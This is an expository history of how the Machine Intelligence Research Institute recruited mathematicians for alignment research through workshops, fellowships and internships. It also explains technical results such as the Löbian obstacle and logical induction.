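# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruited alignment researchers, and why it stopped

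## What MIRI was, and why it looked for mathematicians

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. For most of its history, it studied AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and on any more capable systems that might follow.

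From 2013, MIRI recruited mathematicians to work on alignment through research workshops and, later, summer programmes. It then sought software engineers for research that it mostly kept private. It scaled that research back from late 2020. In 2024, after moving its main effort to policy and public communication, it parted with its last mathematical team.

### From outreach to research

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem he called Friendly AI,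 an early name for alignment.

Until 2004 the institute was effectively Yudkowsky working alone, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It then began to grow, and by 2006 it was putting most of its effort into outreach. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of online essays on how to reason well. The conference's attendees and the essays' readers were also potential recruits. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the community of supporters had grown large enough that qualified researchers were available to hire, if the institute could afford them.

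The institute took its new name on 30 January 2013. Singularity University had just bought the Summit, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. Recruiting also influenced the choice of a very general name, because researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" one (MIRI, 2013). By then the institute had handed its rationality training to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate nonprofit that would later run recruiting programmes with it.

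In April, in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) said it would cut back its outreach and put research first, above all the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had spent three months planning, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. It doubted that more outreach was worth much, particularly as centres at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up the subject with a prestige it could not match.

MIRI focused on mathematics largely because of who was available. It also valued what it called strategic research, on how AI might develop and which interventions might help. But very few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis was in conversations and on mailing lists. The philosophical questions were even harder to work on. Some of them, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely.

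MIRI was a small institute without academic standing, but it could get the attention of mathematicians, which it could not count on from anyone else. Any mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a well-stated mathematical problem, and might work on it out of interest without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, for example, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

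MIRI later called this line of work agent foundations: mathematical research on how an idealised reasoner should reason, decide and trust its successors. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six topics:

- corrigibility, or how to build an AI that accepts correction from its operators
- decision theory for idealised agents
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason about mathematical claims that one has neither proved nor refuted
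- Vingean reflection, or how to reason reliably about successors more intelligent than oneself
- realistic world-models, for an agent that is itself part of the world it models
- value learning

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the agenda, which was given the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016. They chose foundational questions partly because little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would work in detail.

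### The Löbian obstacle

The problem of trusting a successor best shows what skill the work demanded. In this problem a program, the parent, follows the rule that it takes an action only after proving the action safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. The parent can write a successor, a better program that will follow the same rule and use the same T. Writing the successor is itself an action, so the parent must first prove it safe, and the proof looks as though it should take three lines.

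1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. (The parent can establish this by inspecting the successor's code.)
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent cannot avoid line 2 by checking the successor's proofs one at a time in advance, because a successor whose every action it could work out beforehand would hardly be more intelligent than the parent. It needs line 2 as a general principle, and T cannot prove that principle. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that a system like T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ itself.

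The argument for the theorem is short enough to follow without training in logic. For any statement φ, such as "this action is safe", a standard construction gives a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The argument then proceeds within T as follows.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves what L amounts to, namely "if T proves L, then φ".
2. T can verify its own proofs, so if T proves L, T also proves that T proves L.
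3. Put these together, and T proves φ. So far, then: if T proves L, then T proves φ.
4. Now add the principle the parent needs, "if T proves φ, then φ". It follows that if T proves L, then φ.
5. But that statement is equivalent to L, and T has just derived it. So T proves L.
6. By step 4, φ.

These steps work for any φ. A parent that adopted line 2 for all actions could therefore prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. This is the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examined a model with two opposite failures. Under one naive approach, an agent can put off an important task forever, since each version can rely on a later one to do it. In the other failure, according to MIRI's summary announcing the paper, an agent cannot justify "even obviously safe rewrites" of itself.

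An obvious fix, though it works for only finitely many generations, is to give each successor a weaker system than its parent's. A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound, but eventually no weaker system is left to hand down. Each generation can also prove less than the one before it, although successors are meant to improve.

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two odd ways past the obstacle. In the first, each system in an endless chain trusts the next under a condition that it can verify in each case but cannot prove in general. The chain is consistent, but systems in it prove that standard set theory, on which most of mathematics rests, contains a contradiction. The second adds an unknown number k, which drops by one each generation, and lets a system trust its successor as long as k is above zero. It is unclear what k would mean for a real agent.

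In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced the paper, Yudkowsky (2013) argued for a standard of proof because risks add up when a program repeatedly modifies itself. He denied that he was after absolute safety. If each self-modification carries its own independent chance of catastrophe, a long series of them is nearly sure to end badly. For example, a risk of one per cent per rewrite comes to about 63 per cent over a hundred rewrites. Testing average performance leaves that risk in place at every step, while a proof has no separate chance of failure at each step, provided its axioms are true.

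Yudkowsky conceded that a realistic AI would look very different from anything in the paper. He compared the work to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who cannot give it is confused about chess.

One commenter on the post argued that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any single one had only a tiny chance of proving relevant. The commenter asked why it shouldn't be modeled on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own weights. The commenter thought it better to spread careful reasoning and concern for global welfare, and to leave research on safe designs until the shape of AGI was clearer. Yudkowsky answered that any formal starting point was progress, because one can then say exactly what it fails to do. He would also have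 welcomed a paper showing one economy building another with its basic prices intact.

The commenter's doubt has held up in part. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, as any realistic agent would have to. Armstrong gave no positive result, however, and the 2025 paper only sketches basic ones for agents that maximise expected utility. So the difficulty in its strict logical form came from the model, but researchers were still producing first results in 2025 on the underlying question of when an agent can trust what it will become.

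A contributor to the forum discussion *Löb's theorem* tentatively recalled the theorem as a common study-guide prerequisite at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016. The contributor said it mattered much less after Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

### The person MIRI needed

Part of the hiring profile follows from the six steps above. A researcher had to be comfortable with proofs about proofs, where a line that looks harmless can make the whole system worthless, and had to notice when that had happened. Specialist knowledge mattered less, because a good mathematician could learn the logic. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents an introduction to Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, who assumed that his readers had written mathematical proofs and computer programs, but not that they had studied logic or heard of the theorem.

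The harder requirement was choosing what to work on. MIRI hoped that researchers would eventually turn its philosophical questions into mathematical ones. It had in mind precedents such as Claude Shannon's mathematical treatment of information in 1948. In its review of 2013, MIRI called finding and formulating relevant open problems "a challenge in itself" and said the work benefited from several years of specialising. The ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing is usually called research taste.

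Experience during 2013 also weakened one of the arguments for recruiting mathematicians. The April plan had counted on people who would take up the problems as pure mathematics. By the end of the year, many new researchers had encountered the problems, but they had produced less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. He thought this was because people who aim to publish in mathematics journals can work all day on questions very close to the ones that matter and produce nothing useful for Friendly AI. The people who had contributed most had kept that purpose in mind. This narrowed the profile considerably, to people with mathematical ability, taste, and a real concern with the problem itself.

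Such a person is hard to pick out from a CV. Degrees and publications are fair evidence of mathematical ability, but publications mostly show that someone can solve problems that researchers in an established field already recognise. Friendly AI was not an established field in 2013, and hardly any academic supervisor could have vouched for a student's judgement in it. MIRI's workshop participants that year were almost all under thirty, with few publications, and fewer than half had a doctorate. Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, is the clearest case. MIRI judged that he could not have attended a workshop in 2013 if he had not worked through several textbooks on its list of recommended courses.

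Credentials were still useful to MIRI. It wanted more experienced participants because they would know the related results, have productive research habits and be able to write papers that passed peer review. These candidates had the records that were easiest to judge, but they were among the hardest to interest. Leading researchers most often complained to Muehlhauser that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend.

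MIRI chose to watch people work before offering them jobs. In its April plan, it said it might or might not hire new mathematicians that year. Money was short, and MIRI preferred to try out different people and formats at small workshops, which cost about $5,000 each, until it knew more about how to produce the research efficiently.

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and only one of them, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. The other four, Muehlhauser, Louie Helm, Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, ran the organisation. Muehlhauser defended this four-to-one ratio by arguing that people who can run an institute are easier to find than people who can do the research, so the few researchers should be free of everything else. He expected the share of non-research staff to fall as MIRI hired. The search for mathematicians occupied most of the first of the four phases described below.

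| Years | Main work | What opened the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, and help for the young alignment field outside MIRI | The decision of early 2013 to put research before outreach |
| 2017–2020 | Software-heavy alignment research, with agent foundations continuing beside it | New research directions begun in 2017 |
| 2021–2022 | A search for better plans, with smaller-scale support for both research programmes | The leadership's loss of confidence in the 2017 directions, made public in December 2020 |
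| 2023 onward | Policy and public communication, with research a lower priority | A change of strategy in 2023 |

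## Finding mathematicians through research workshops, 2012–2016

MIRI tried the workshop format before it committed to research. From 11 to 18 November 2012, four people met to study how a system can reason about its own reasoning. They were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google.

They developed Christiano's idea about truth. A formal language that could define truth for its own sentences could also express the liar paradox, a sentence that denies its own truth. Christiano's approach gives sentences probabilities and lets the language describe those probabilities. By the end of the week, the group had shown that a careful version avoids many of the classical paradoxes of self-reference. MIRI (2013) thought a similar approach might get around the Löbian obstacle, a program's difficulty in proving its successor safe, but nobody had yet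 tried.

### Five workshops in 2013

That week led MIRI to hold more workshops, which were meant to find people worth hiring, introduce more researchers to the problems, and make progress on those problems. For a three-week workshop in April 2013, MIRI gathered as many people as it could to work on as many problems as possible. It wanted to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute later. Twelve people took part, but only five stayed the whole time because of scheduling. The other workshops that year lasted a week each and had narrower topics.

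| Workshop | Participants | Topic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–24 April, Berkeley | 12 | Many open problems at once | Progress on truth in probabilistic logic, cooperation between programs, and the Löbian obstacle |
| 8–14 July, Berkeley | 8 | Reasoning without knowing every consequence of one's beliefs; the Löbian obstacle | A proof that one way of learning mathematical generalisations can fail |
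| 7–13 September, Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | New toy problems, and extensions of the April work on cooperation |
| 23–29 November, Oxford | 11 | The same topics as in July | Partial results, which the December workshop developed |
| 14–20 December, Berkeley | 13 | The same topics as in July | Seven short technical reports |

The April work on cooperation, led by Patrick LaVictoire, shows what participants could achieve. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version studied, the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

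Löb's theorem, which stops a parent program from trusting its successor, solves this problem. By inspecting the code, one can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then both cooperate". The theorem says that a system able to prove a statement of that form can also prove the statement's conclusion. So there is a proof that both cooperate, and programs that search for long enough will find it. A program that always defects gains nothing, because its opponent will never find a proof that it cooperates.

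The July workshop made less progress per day, according to MIRI, and its chief result was negative. It built on work by Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Some statements claim that "every number has this property", where a calculation can check any single number. A reasoner might learn such claims as a scientist learns a regularity, with its confidence approaching certainty as more cases pass. The participants proved that if a scheme does this for every true claim of that form, its probability for some true claims of a more complex form, "for every number there is another number such that...", can fall to zero.

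Muehlhauser felt that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years. He acknowledged that this was a low bar, since MIRI had not previously tried to publish such research. He also thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013, most of it unpublished, than MIRI and its workshops made that year.

### Bringing newcomers up to speed

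Very few people outside MIRI's circle knew the problems, so MIRI had to teach newcomers before it could test them. Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials. About 35 people, including some who came only for the first day, learned about problems they had not known well. In December, the mathematician Nik Weaver taught a tutorial on his paper responding to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on self-modifying agents.

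MIRI also wrote the problems up. During 2013 it published accounts of four of them:

- how an agent should decide when others can predict its decision procedure
- the Löbian obstacle
- cooperation between programs
- how an agent can learn about a world that it is itself part of

The paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of researchers' time, when MIRI had one full-time researcher. For the fourth problem, Yudkowsky instead wrote his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned them into posts for LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. The first post appeared in December 2013. By March 2014, Bensinger was working part-time for MIRI on these posts.

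The third aid, *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, went online in March 2013. It recommended studying mathematics and theoretical computer science, and listed courses in those subjects at four leading universities, with online courses for everyone else. Only about a dozen people contacted MIRI about the list that year, but its page had more unique views than MIRI's donation page, and its readers included Nate Soares.

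### Applicants, participants and the first two hires

MIRI opened an application form for future workshops in June 2013. By the end of the year it had received 227 applications, excluding spam and applications from people who clearly could not do mathematical research, and had processed 180 of them. It judged a third of those 180 applicants promising, and 23 of these 60 attended a workshop that year. MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of the 23, so the form reached people its network had missed.

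The five workshops had 35 participants in all, however they came to attend, plus seven visitors who came only for a first day. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held university posts at assistant professor level or above, and three were women. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, their median score was 8.5 out of 10.

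MIRI hired two of the 35 in early 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Dividing those two hires by the 227 applications would give a misleading hiring rate, because Fallenstein was on the list of people expected at the April workshop, which took place before the application form existed.

Fallenstein had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Vienna. In late 2012, before attending any workshop, she proposed an approach to the Löbian obstacle that MIRI later described as perhaps the last big advance on that problem for several years. She then attended four of the 2013 workshops, where she worked on this approach and on cooperation between programs. By the time MIRI offered her a job, it could judge her by more than a year of her research.

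MIRI had much less evidence about Soares. He was a software engineer at Google with degrees in computer science and economics, and had taken only two mathematics courses outside his computer science department. From August to December 2013, he studied for nearly 500 hours, by his own estimate, while keeping his job, and finished five of the seven textbooks he opened. MIRI invited him to the first two days of the December workshop and told him he could stay longer if things went well.

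Soares helped Fallenstein find "Fallenstein's monster", a result about self-modifying agents, and wrote the technical report on it. MIRI said he had shown he could contribute in several ways, including writing. He first became a research associate, which at the time was an unpaid role, and started full-time on 1 April 2014. He said in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* that he wrote a dozen papers in his first year or so on the staff, half of them as the main author.

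MIRI would have missed Soares if it had judged him by his CV, and it found him through the workshop at little cost. But MIRI saw only how well he did after months of preparation. It could not tell how many others would have done as well with the same preparation, and few people with full-time jobs will spend 500 hours studying for the chance of a two-day invitation.

Muehlhauser announced both appointments at a party for local supporters in March 2014. He invited long-time followers to note the date as the moment when "MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team".

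### What Muehlhauser learned

Muehlhauser called the year a promising start on the strength of two hires and a set of results, but he thought MIRI had to get better at attracting experienced people and explaining itself. Most participants had been young and had published little, and leading researchers found MIRI's writing too informal or unclear. As an example of that complaint, he cited a conversation with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford that MIRI had recorded and transcribed. Steinhardt had been on the list of people expected at the April workshop, so at least some of the criticism came from people who had looked closely at the work.

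One answer was to make the problems look less strange. For every open problem Yudkowsky had described, Muehlhauser had found related earlier work by academics. For instance, economists and philosophers had written about how rational agents might cooperate with copies of themselves, and engineers had studied machines that hand control back to people. He concluded that researchers could present much of the work as ordinary mathematics, philosophy or computer science, without mentioning Friendly AI.

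This was in tension with Muehlhauser's explanation for the shortage of independent work, which was that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics drifted away from what mattered for AI. So presenting the problems that way was most likely to attract an established logician, but also most likely to produce work of no use to MIRI. Muehlhauser did not say how to reconcile the two views. In practice, nearly everyone MIRI hired had worked with it for some time first.

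### Veterans and beginners, 2014–2016

MIRI had used its week-long workshops both to teach newcomers and to advance the research, but it now began to separate the two. In May 2014 it held a nine-day workshop for people who had already attended at least one, so that nobody would need to catch up. Nine people came, including all four from the 2012 trial. The workshop was one of several formats Muehlhauser wanted to compare. Because it was limited to past attendees, MIRI was unlikely to find new people through it.

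In 2015, as Soares took over as executive director, MIRI instead held six introductory workshops between May and August. Each lasted three days and covered one topic from the new research agenda. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on trusting more intelligent successors. The participant lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* show the same four MIRI researchers at all six workshops, and 40 outsiders in total. Five of the outsiders had attended a workshop in 2013, and the other 35 were not on any earlier list.

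Newcomers could also start without attending a workshop. In the research guide that replaced the course list, MIRI warned that the wait between workshops was often long and that places were limited. It suggested that readers could instead find an open problem on its Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public site launched in 2015, and post a solution. A posted solution gave MIRI much the same evidence about a newcomer as a workshop would, and it didn't require travel.

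How many workshop participants MIRI could hire depended on its funding. MIRI made its 2015 plans conditional on its summer fundraiser, which raised about $630,000, a record for the institute. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credited both the fundraiser and the summer workshops for its plans to hire Scott Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) also credited that year's new summer fellows programme. Garrabrant joined in December. Bárász, who had been at the 2012 trial, was still planning in July 2016 to join later.

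The table lists the researchers who joined after Fallenstein and Soares, up to mid-2017.

| Researcher | Joined | Background and route |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | Previously at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Quixey; led the work on cooperation between programs at the 2013 workshops and returned in 2014 |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Had worked with Fallenstein and Christiano on how agents can reason about equally powerful agents without paradox |
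| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | Mathematician with a doctorate from UC Berkeley, co-founder of CFAR and former trader at Jane Street; attended the July 2013 workshop |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics from UCLA; attended the first introductory workshop in May 2015, then became a paid research associate |
| Ryan Carey | September 2016 | Assistant research fellow on a fixed term, hired to support Taylor's work on machine learning |
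| Marcello Herreshoff | April 2017 | Mathematics degree from Stanford and five years as a software engineer at Google; took part in the 2012 trial |
| Sam Eisenstat | April 2017 | Studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo and worked on deep learning at Google; attended the May 2015 workshop |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | June 2017 | On leave from a doctoral programme in logic at UC Berkeley; paid research associate from 2015 |

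At least six of these eight had attended a MIRI workshop before they joined the staff, but for several of them the workshop was only part of a long acquaintance with MIRI. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on Friendly AI in the 2000s, and more than four years passed between the 2012 trial and his appointment, which MIRI (2017) announced together with Eisenstat's. Eisenstat had already shown the quality of his work by refuting a conjecture that Garrabrant proposed at the May 2015 workshop, and then refuting a version that others had revised.

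The research associate position was an intermediate step between attending a workshop and being hired. Most associates were unpaid until 2015. After that year's summer fundraiser, MIRI began paying associates at other institutions to spend significant time on its projects, which let it observe their work for much longer than a weekend workshop did. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen were both associates before joining MIRI.

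The research staff still grew slowly. It went from three to six in 2015, after allowing for Soares's move into management. MIRI then aimed for about ten, but in its review of 2016 it reported only seven and described growth as "somewhat slower than expected". It had chosen to spend much of that year settling in the new researchers and writing up results.

By then MIRI had also begun looking for participants with a background in machine learning. It held three workshops for them in the second half of 2016, in support of a new research agenda led by Taylor. Most participants in the November workshop on the older mathematical problems were veterans.

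### Logical induction

The most important research from these hires was *Logical Induction*, a paper that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor released in September 2016. MIRI called the framework "possibly our most significant technical result to date".

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. Most people would give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of π is a 7, even though the digit is not random and a long enough calculation would settle it. Standard probability theory cannot describe this kind of doubt because it requires logically equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. Given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem must have probability 1, including those that nobody has proved.

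In late 2015, MIRI's researchers split the problem into two tasks. A good reasoner should respect the logical relations it knows about. If a program cannot output both a 3 and a 7, for example, the probabilities of the two outputs should add up to at most 1. The reasoner should also notice statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. The researchers had a simple algorithm for each task, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to do both tasks at once.

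"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

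This one condition forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose it keeps pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents, for one distant digit of π after another. A trader can sell it those shares every time. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, the trader takes in 20 cents a share and pays out 10 cents on average, so its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so its price must settle near 10 cents. The same argument applies to any pattern that a fast program can exploit.

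The paper also shows that an algorithm meeting the condition exists. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explained the idea to other mathematicians, and a reader, Oscar Cunningham, outlined the construction in the comments:

1. Combine all the possible fast traders, suitably weighted, into one big trader that can exploit any prices that one of them can exploit.
2. Require every trader's bets to change smoothly as prices change, with no sudden jump from buying to selling.
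3. Use a standard result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, to show that there are always prices at which the big trader has no profitable bet.
4. Find those prices and adopt them as the reasoner's probabilities.

A logical inductor can also have beliefs about its own beliefs. A reasoner that dealt only in true and false would face a paradox if given a statement that amounts to "my probability for this statement today is below 50 per cent". The inductor's price for the statement instead moves very close to 50 cents and hovers around it, in a way that no fast trader can predict. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that the inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This bears directly on the problem of trusting a successor, which MIRI had planned to put aside in 2016 after years without a major advance. MIRI then found that logical induction solved several versions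 of the problem.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and MIRI presented it as theory. It also cannot focus on a particular question that matters for a decision. The philosopher David Corfield raised this in the discussion of Yuan's post. He also doubted that the theory captured how mathematicians come to believe a conjecture, which is often by analogy with something already proved. Benson-Tilsen replied that an inductor will pick up an analogy if a fast program can list the matching pairs of statements. The mathematician Mike Shulman thought few real analogies could be written down that way, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

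Yuan was enthusiastic about the paper, but he was not an outsider, having attended MIRI workshops in 2013 and 2014. The paper also got attention elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a "major 130-page paper" in *Stuff That's Happened*. Garrabrant and co-authors took the subject to TARK, an academic conference on reasoning and knowledge, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Reviewers for the funder Open Philanthropy were much more critical of several other MIRI papers they looked at in 2016.

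"Logical Induction" had five authors, who had come to MIRI in different ways. Critch was already connected to MIRI through CFAR when he attended the July 2013 workshop, two years before his appointment. Soares had taught himself the mathematics from the course list. Taylor had done research with Fallenstein and Christiano. Garrabrant was a doctoral student at UCLA when he attended his first listed workshop in May 2015, sixteen months before the paper appeared. Benson-Tilsen had also written a paper with Soares on the goals that very different AI systems might share. He was still a research associate when "Logical Induction" came out, and joined the staff nine months later.

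## Summer fellowships and internships, 2015–2019

MIRI had only about five days after the tutorials to judge a newcomer at a one-week workshop, and in that time a slow starter could look much like someone who would never contribute. In 2015 MIRI and CFAR began a summer fellows programme of two to three weeks, which gave them time to teach people first and then watch them work. In 2018 MIRI also took on interns for about two and a half months each, long enough to start a substantial piece of research.

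### The first programme, July 2015

Anna Salamon of CFAR announced the programme on 28 April 2015, and it ran from 7 to 26 July, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. MIRI paid CFAR to run it. A conference in Puerto Rico early that year had drawn new attention to AI safety, and MIRI was preparing to grow. In *An Astounding Year* (2015), published a week into the programme, MIRI described the aim as loosening "our talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do its kind of research.

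The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge, but set no formal prerequisites. They expected fellows to arrive with very different strengths, to teach each other, and to split into groups where their levels were too far apart. Applicants signed up for an interview with a two-minute form, so the organisers must have chosen fellows mainly by interview. The programme was free, and the organisers offered help with travel costs in cases of exceptional need. They would run the programme only if they found at least 14 good participants.

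A reader of the announcement objected that it came too late, since most people would already have summer plans and few could arrange three weeks away from work or study at such short notice. The reader also suspected that the better candidates were the most likely to have other plans. The organisers admitted that the programme was a last-minute idea and that they had considered waiting a year, but they went ahead because they were pleased with the number and quality of the applications. They said they could not have planned it a year earlier, because AI risk had only recently become a respectable topic. Many people strong in mathematics who would once have been hard to interest were now applying.

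This explains the late start but only partly answers the objection, because the organisers could not see who had failed to apply. They also gave about as little notice in 2016 as in 2015. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) came out on 28 March for a programme in June, although CFAR had mentioned the previous December that there would be a second programme.

The dates caused trouble again in 2018. A commenter on the announcement *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* was interested in attending but pointed out that the programme clashed with three AI conferences, including ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers replied that academic calendars and staff availability had determined the dates, and promised to take the conferences into account next time. In 2019 they closed applications on 31 March and sent out decisions in April,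 which gave successful applicants more than three months to make arrangements before the programme began on 9 August.

### What the fellows did

The 2016 programme lasted 16 days and had 14 fellows, who ranged from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) divides it into four parts:

1. Fellows spent four days on a CFAR retreat, followed by a rest day.
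2. They took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda.
3. They worked together on research topics for three days, much as at a MIRI workshop, and then had another day off.
4. They spent three days on other activities. They practised forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, met MIRI's researchers one to one, and planned future research and collaborations. They also discussed the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways to break a system.

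These fellows had less time set aside for research than people at a week-long workshop, but the longer format gave them more preparation and gave MIRI's staff more time to get to know them. A researcher who had taught someone for two days and worked beside them for three could then ask them one-on-one what they would do next. That question bears directly on research taste, which MIRI found hard to judge from a CV.

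The retreat covered CFAR's general techniques for reasoning and acting well. In 2018 the organisers also planned to teach fellows how to reason about philosophically confusing questions and how to forecast developments in AI. They offered crash courses in three of MIRI's subjects: decision theory, logical uncertainty and reflection, which includes the problem of trusting a successor. In 2019 they added material on the main disagreements among leading alignment researchers and the arguments on each side. This would have helped fellows compare MIRI's approach with others, though the programme still centred on MIRI's view of the problem.

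The organisers also began to ask for written work. On 10 July 2018 they gave everyone a full day to write up ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a new public site for technical research. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* collects the 28 resulting posts. In one, a participant argued that agents that learn from human behaviour can't learn values that humans haven't learned yet. Other posts covered problems with the idea of a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is.

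These posts let MIRI compare what many people had written under the same deadline, and outsiders could read them too. But a one-day deadline favours people who already have an idea and write quickly. A day's writing is weaker evidence that someone could keep working on a hard problem for months.

### Rationality training in a selection process

CFAR's training was useful in a young field where researchers had to catch many of their own mistakes. In 2019, for example, the organisers wanted fellows to practise noticing gaps in an explanation and asking why they believed a prediction about AI. Over several days of these exercises, staff could also see how a candidate reasoned about questions with no textbook answer.

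It is much less clear that the fellows became better at reasoning. Nate Soares called the first programme a "resounding success" in CFAR's review of 2015. A participant replied that it was not at all clear anyone had gained new skills. The participant thought fellows had learned new ideas, used skills they already had, become convinced of various positions and made connections, and that this was more than enough to explain why MIRI hired some of them.

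Soares answered that he had not claimed even the median participant gained skills. He would have expected a three-week programme to move a few people slightly towards alignment research. He considered the programme a resounding success if at least one very talented person became an alignment researcher because of it.

Soares defends the programme well as recruitment, but he concedes most of the participant's point about training. A year later MIRI said that the programme's primary focus was developing new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, and that finding future staff was a further benefit, so by that standard one excellent hire would not be enough to justify it. CFAR had no measurements that could settle the matter. In 2015 it had devised a score for how useful participants were before and after training, but found it too unwieldy and socially awkward to use regularly.

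CFAR later published figures that seem more favourable. In its impact report for 2017, it rated how much its alumni's expected impact on the world had increased, on a scale from 0.1 to 10. The increase from its special AI programmes, including the summer fellows programme, was roughly 3.3 times that from its ordinary workshops.

But the organisers had chosen the fellows for their promise in alignment, and people already involved in the surrounding community tended to score higher anyway. People whose impact came mainly through working with MIRI or similar organisations also had the highest average scores. A programme that found staff for MIRI would therefore do well on this scale even if its exercises taught nothing. CFAR (2017) also published case studies of its alumni, but it chose people who were already doing relevant work and had to guess what they would have done without CFAR.

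Including the training also risked selecting for the wrong traits. A strong mathematician might have no patience for a retreat on how to think, while someone who already knew CFAR's vocabulary could seem a better reasoner than they were. One reader of the 2015 review worried that CFAR was shifting from improving people's rationality to funnelling them into MIRI, and compared the result to cult recruitment. Someone who had worked at CFAR later wrote that most of its effort from 2015 to 2018 did not go into recruiting for MIRI, but that CFAR did intend the fellows programme to steer promising people there.

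The evidence better supports the retreat as a way to get to know candidates than as a way to improve them. MIRI could have tested this by running one programme with the retreat and another with more research in its place, then comparing the fellows' work. But it ran only one programme of 14 to 30 people each year, so it would have taken a long time to learn much from the comparison.

### Applicants and hires

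MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places that year, compared with 50 for 20 places in 2017. The share of applicants the organisers could accept fell from two in five to fewer than one in five, even though they had first planned for 20 to 24 fellows in 2018. MIRI called the applicants extremely strong. It also thought the 2018 programme, which was more mathematical than the one before, had got further into alignment problems and started more lasting collaborations.

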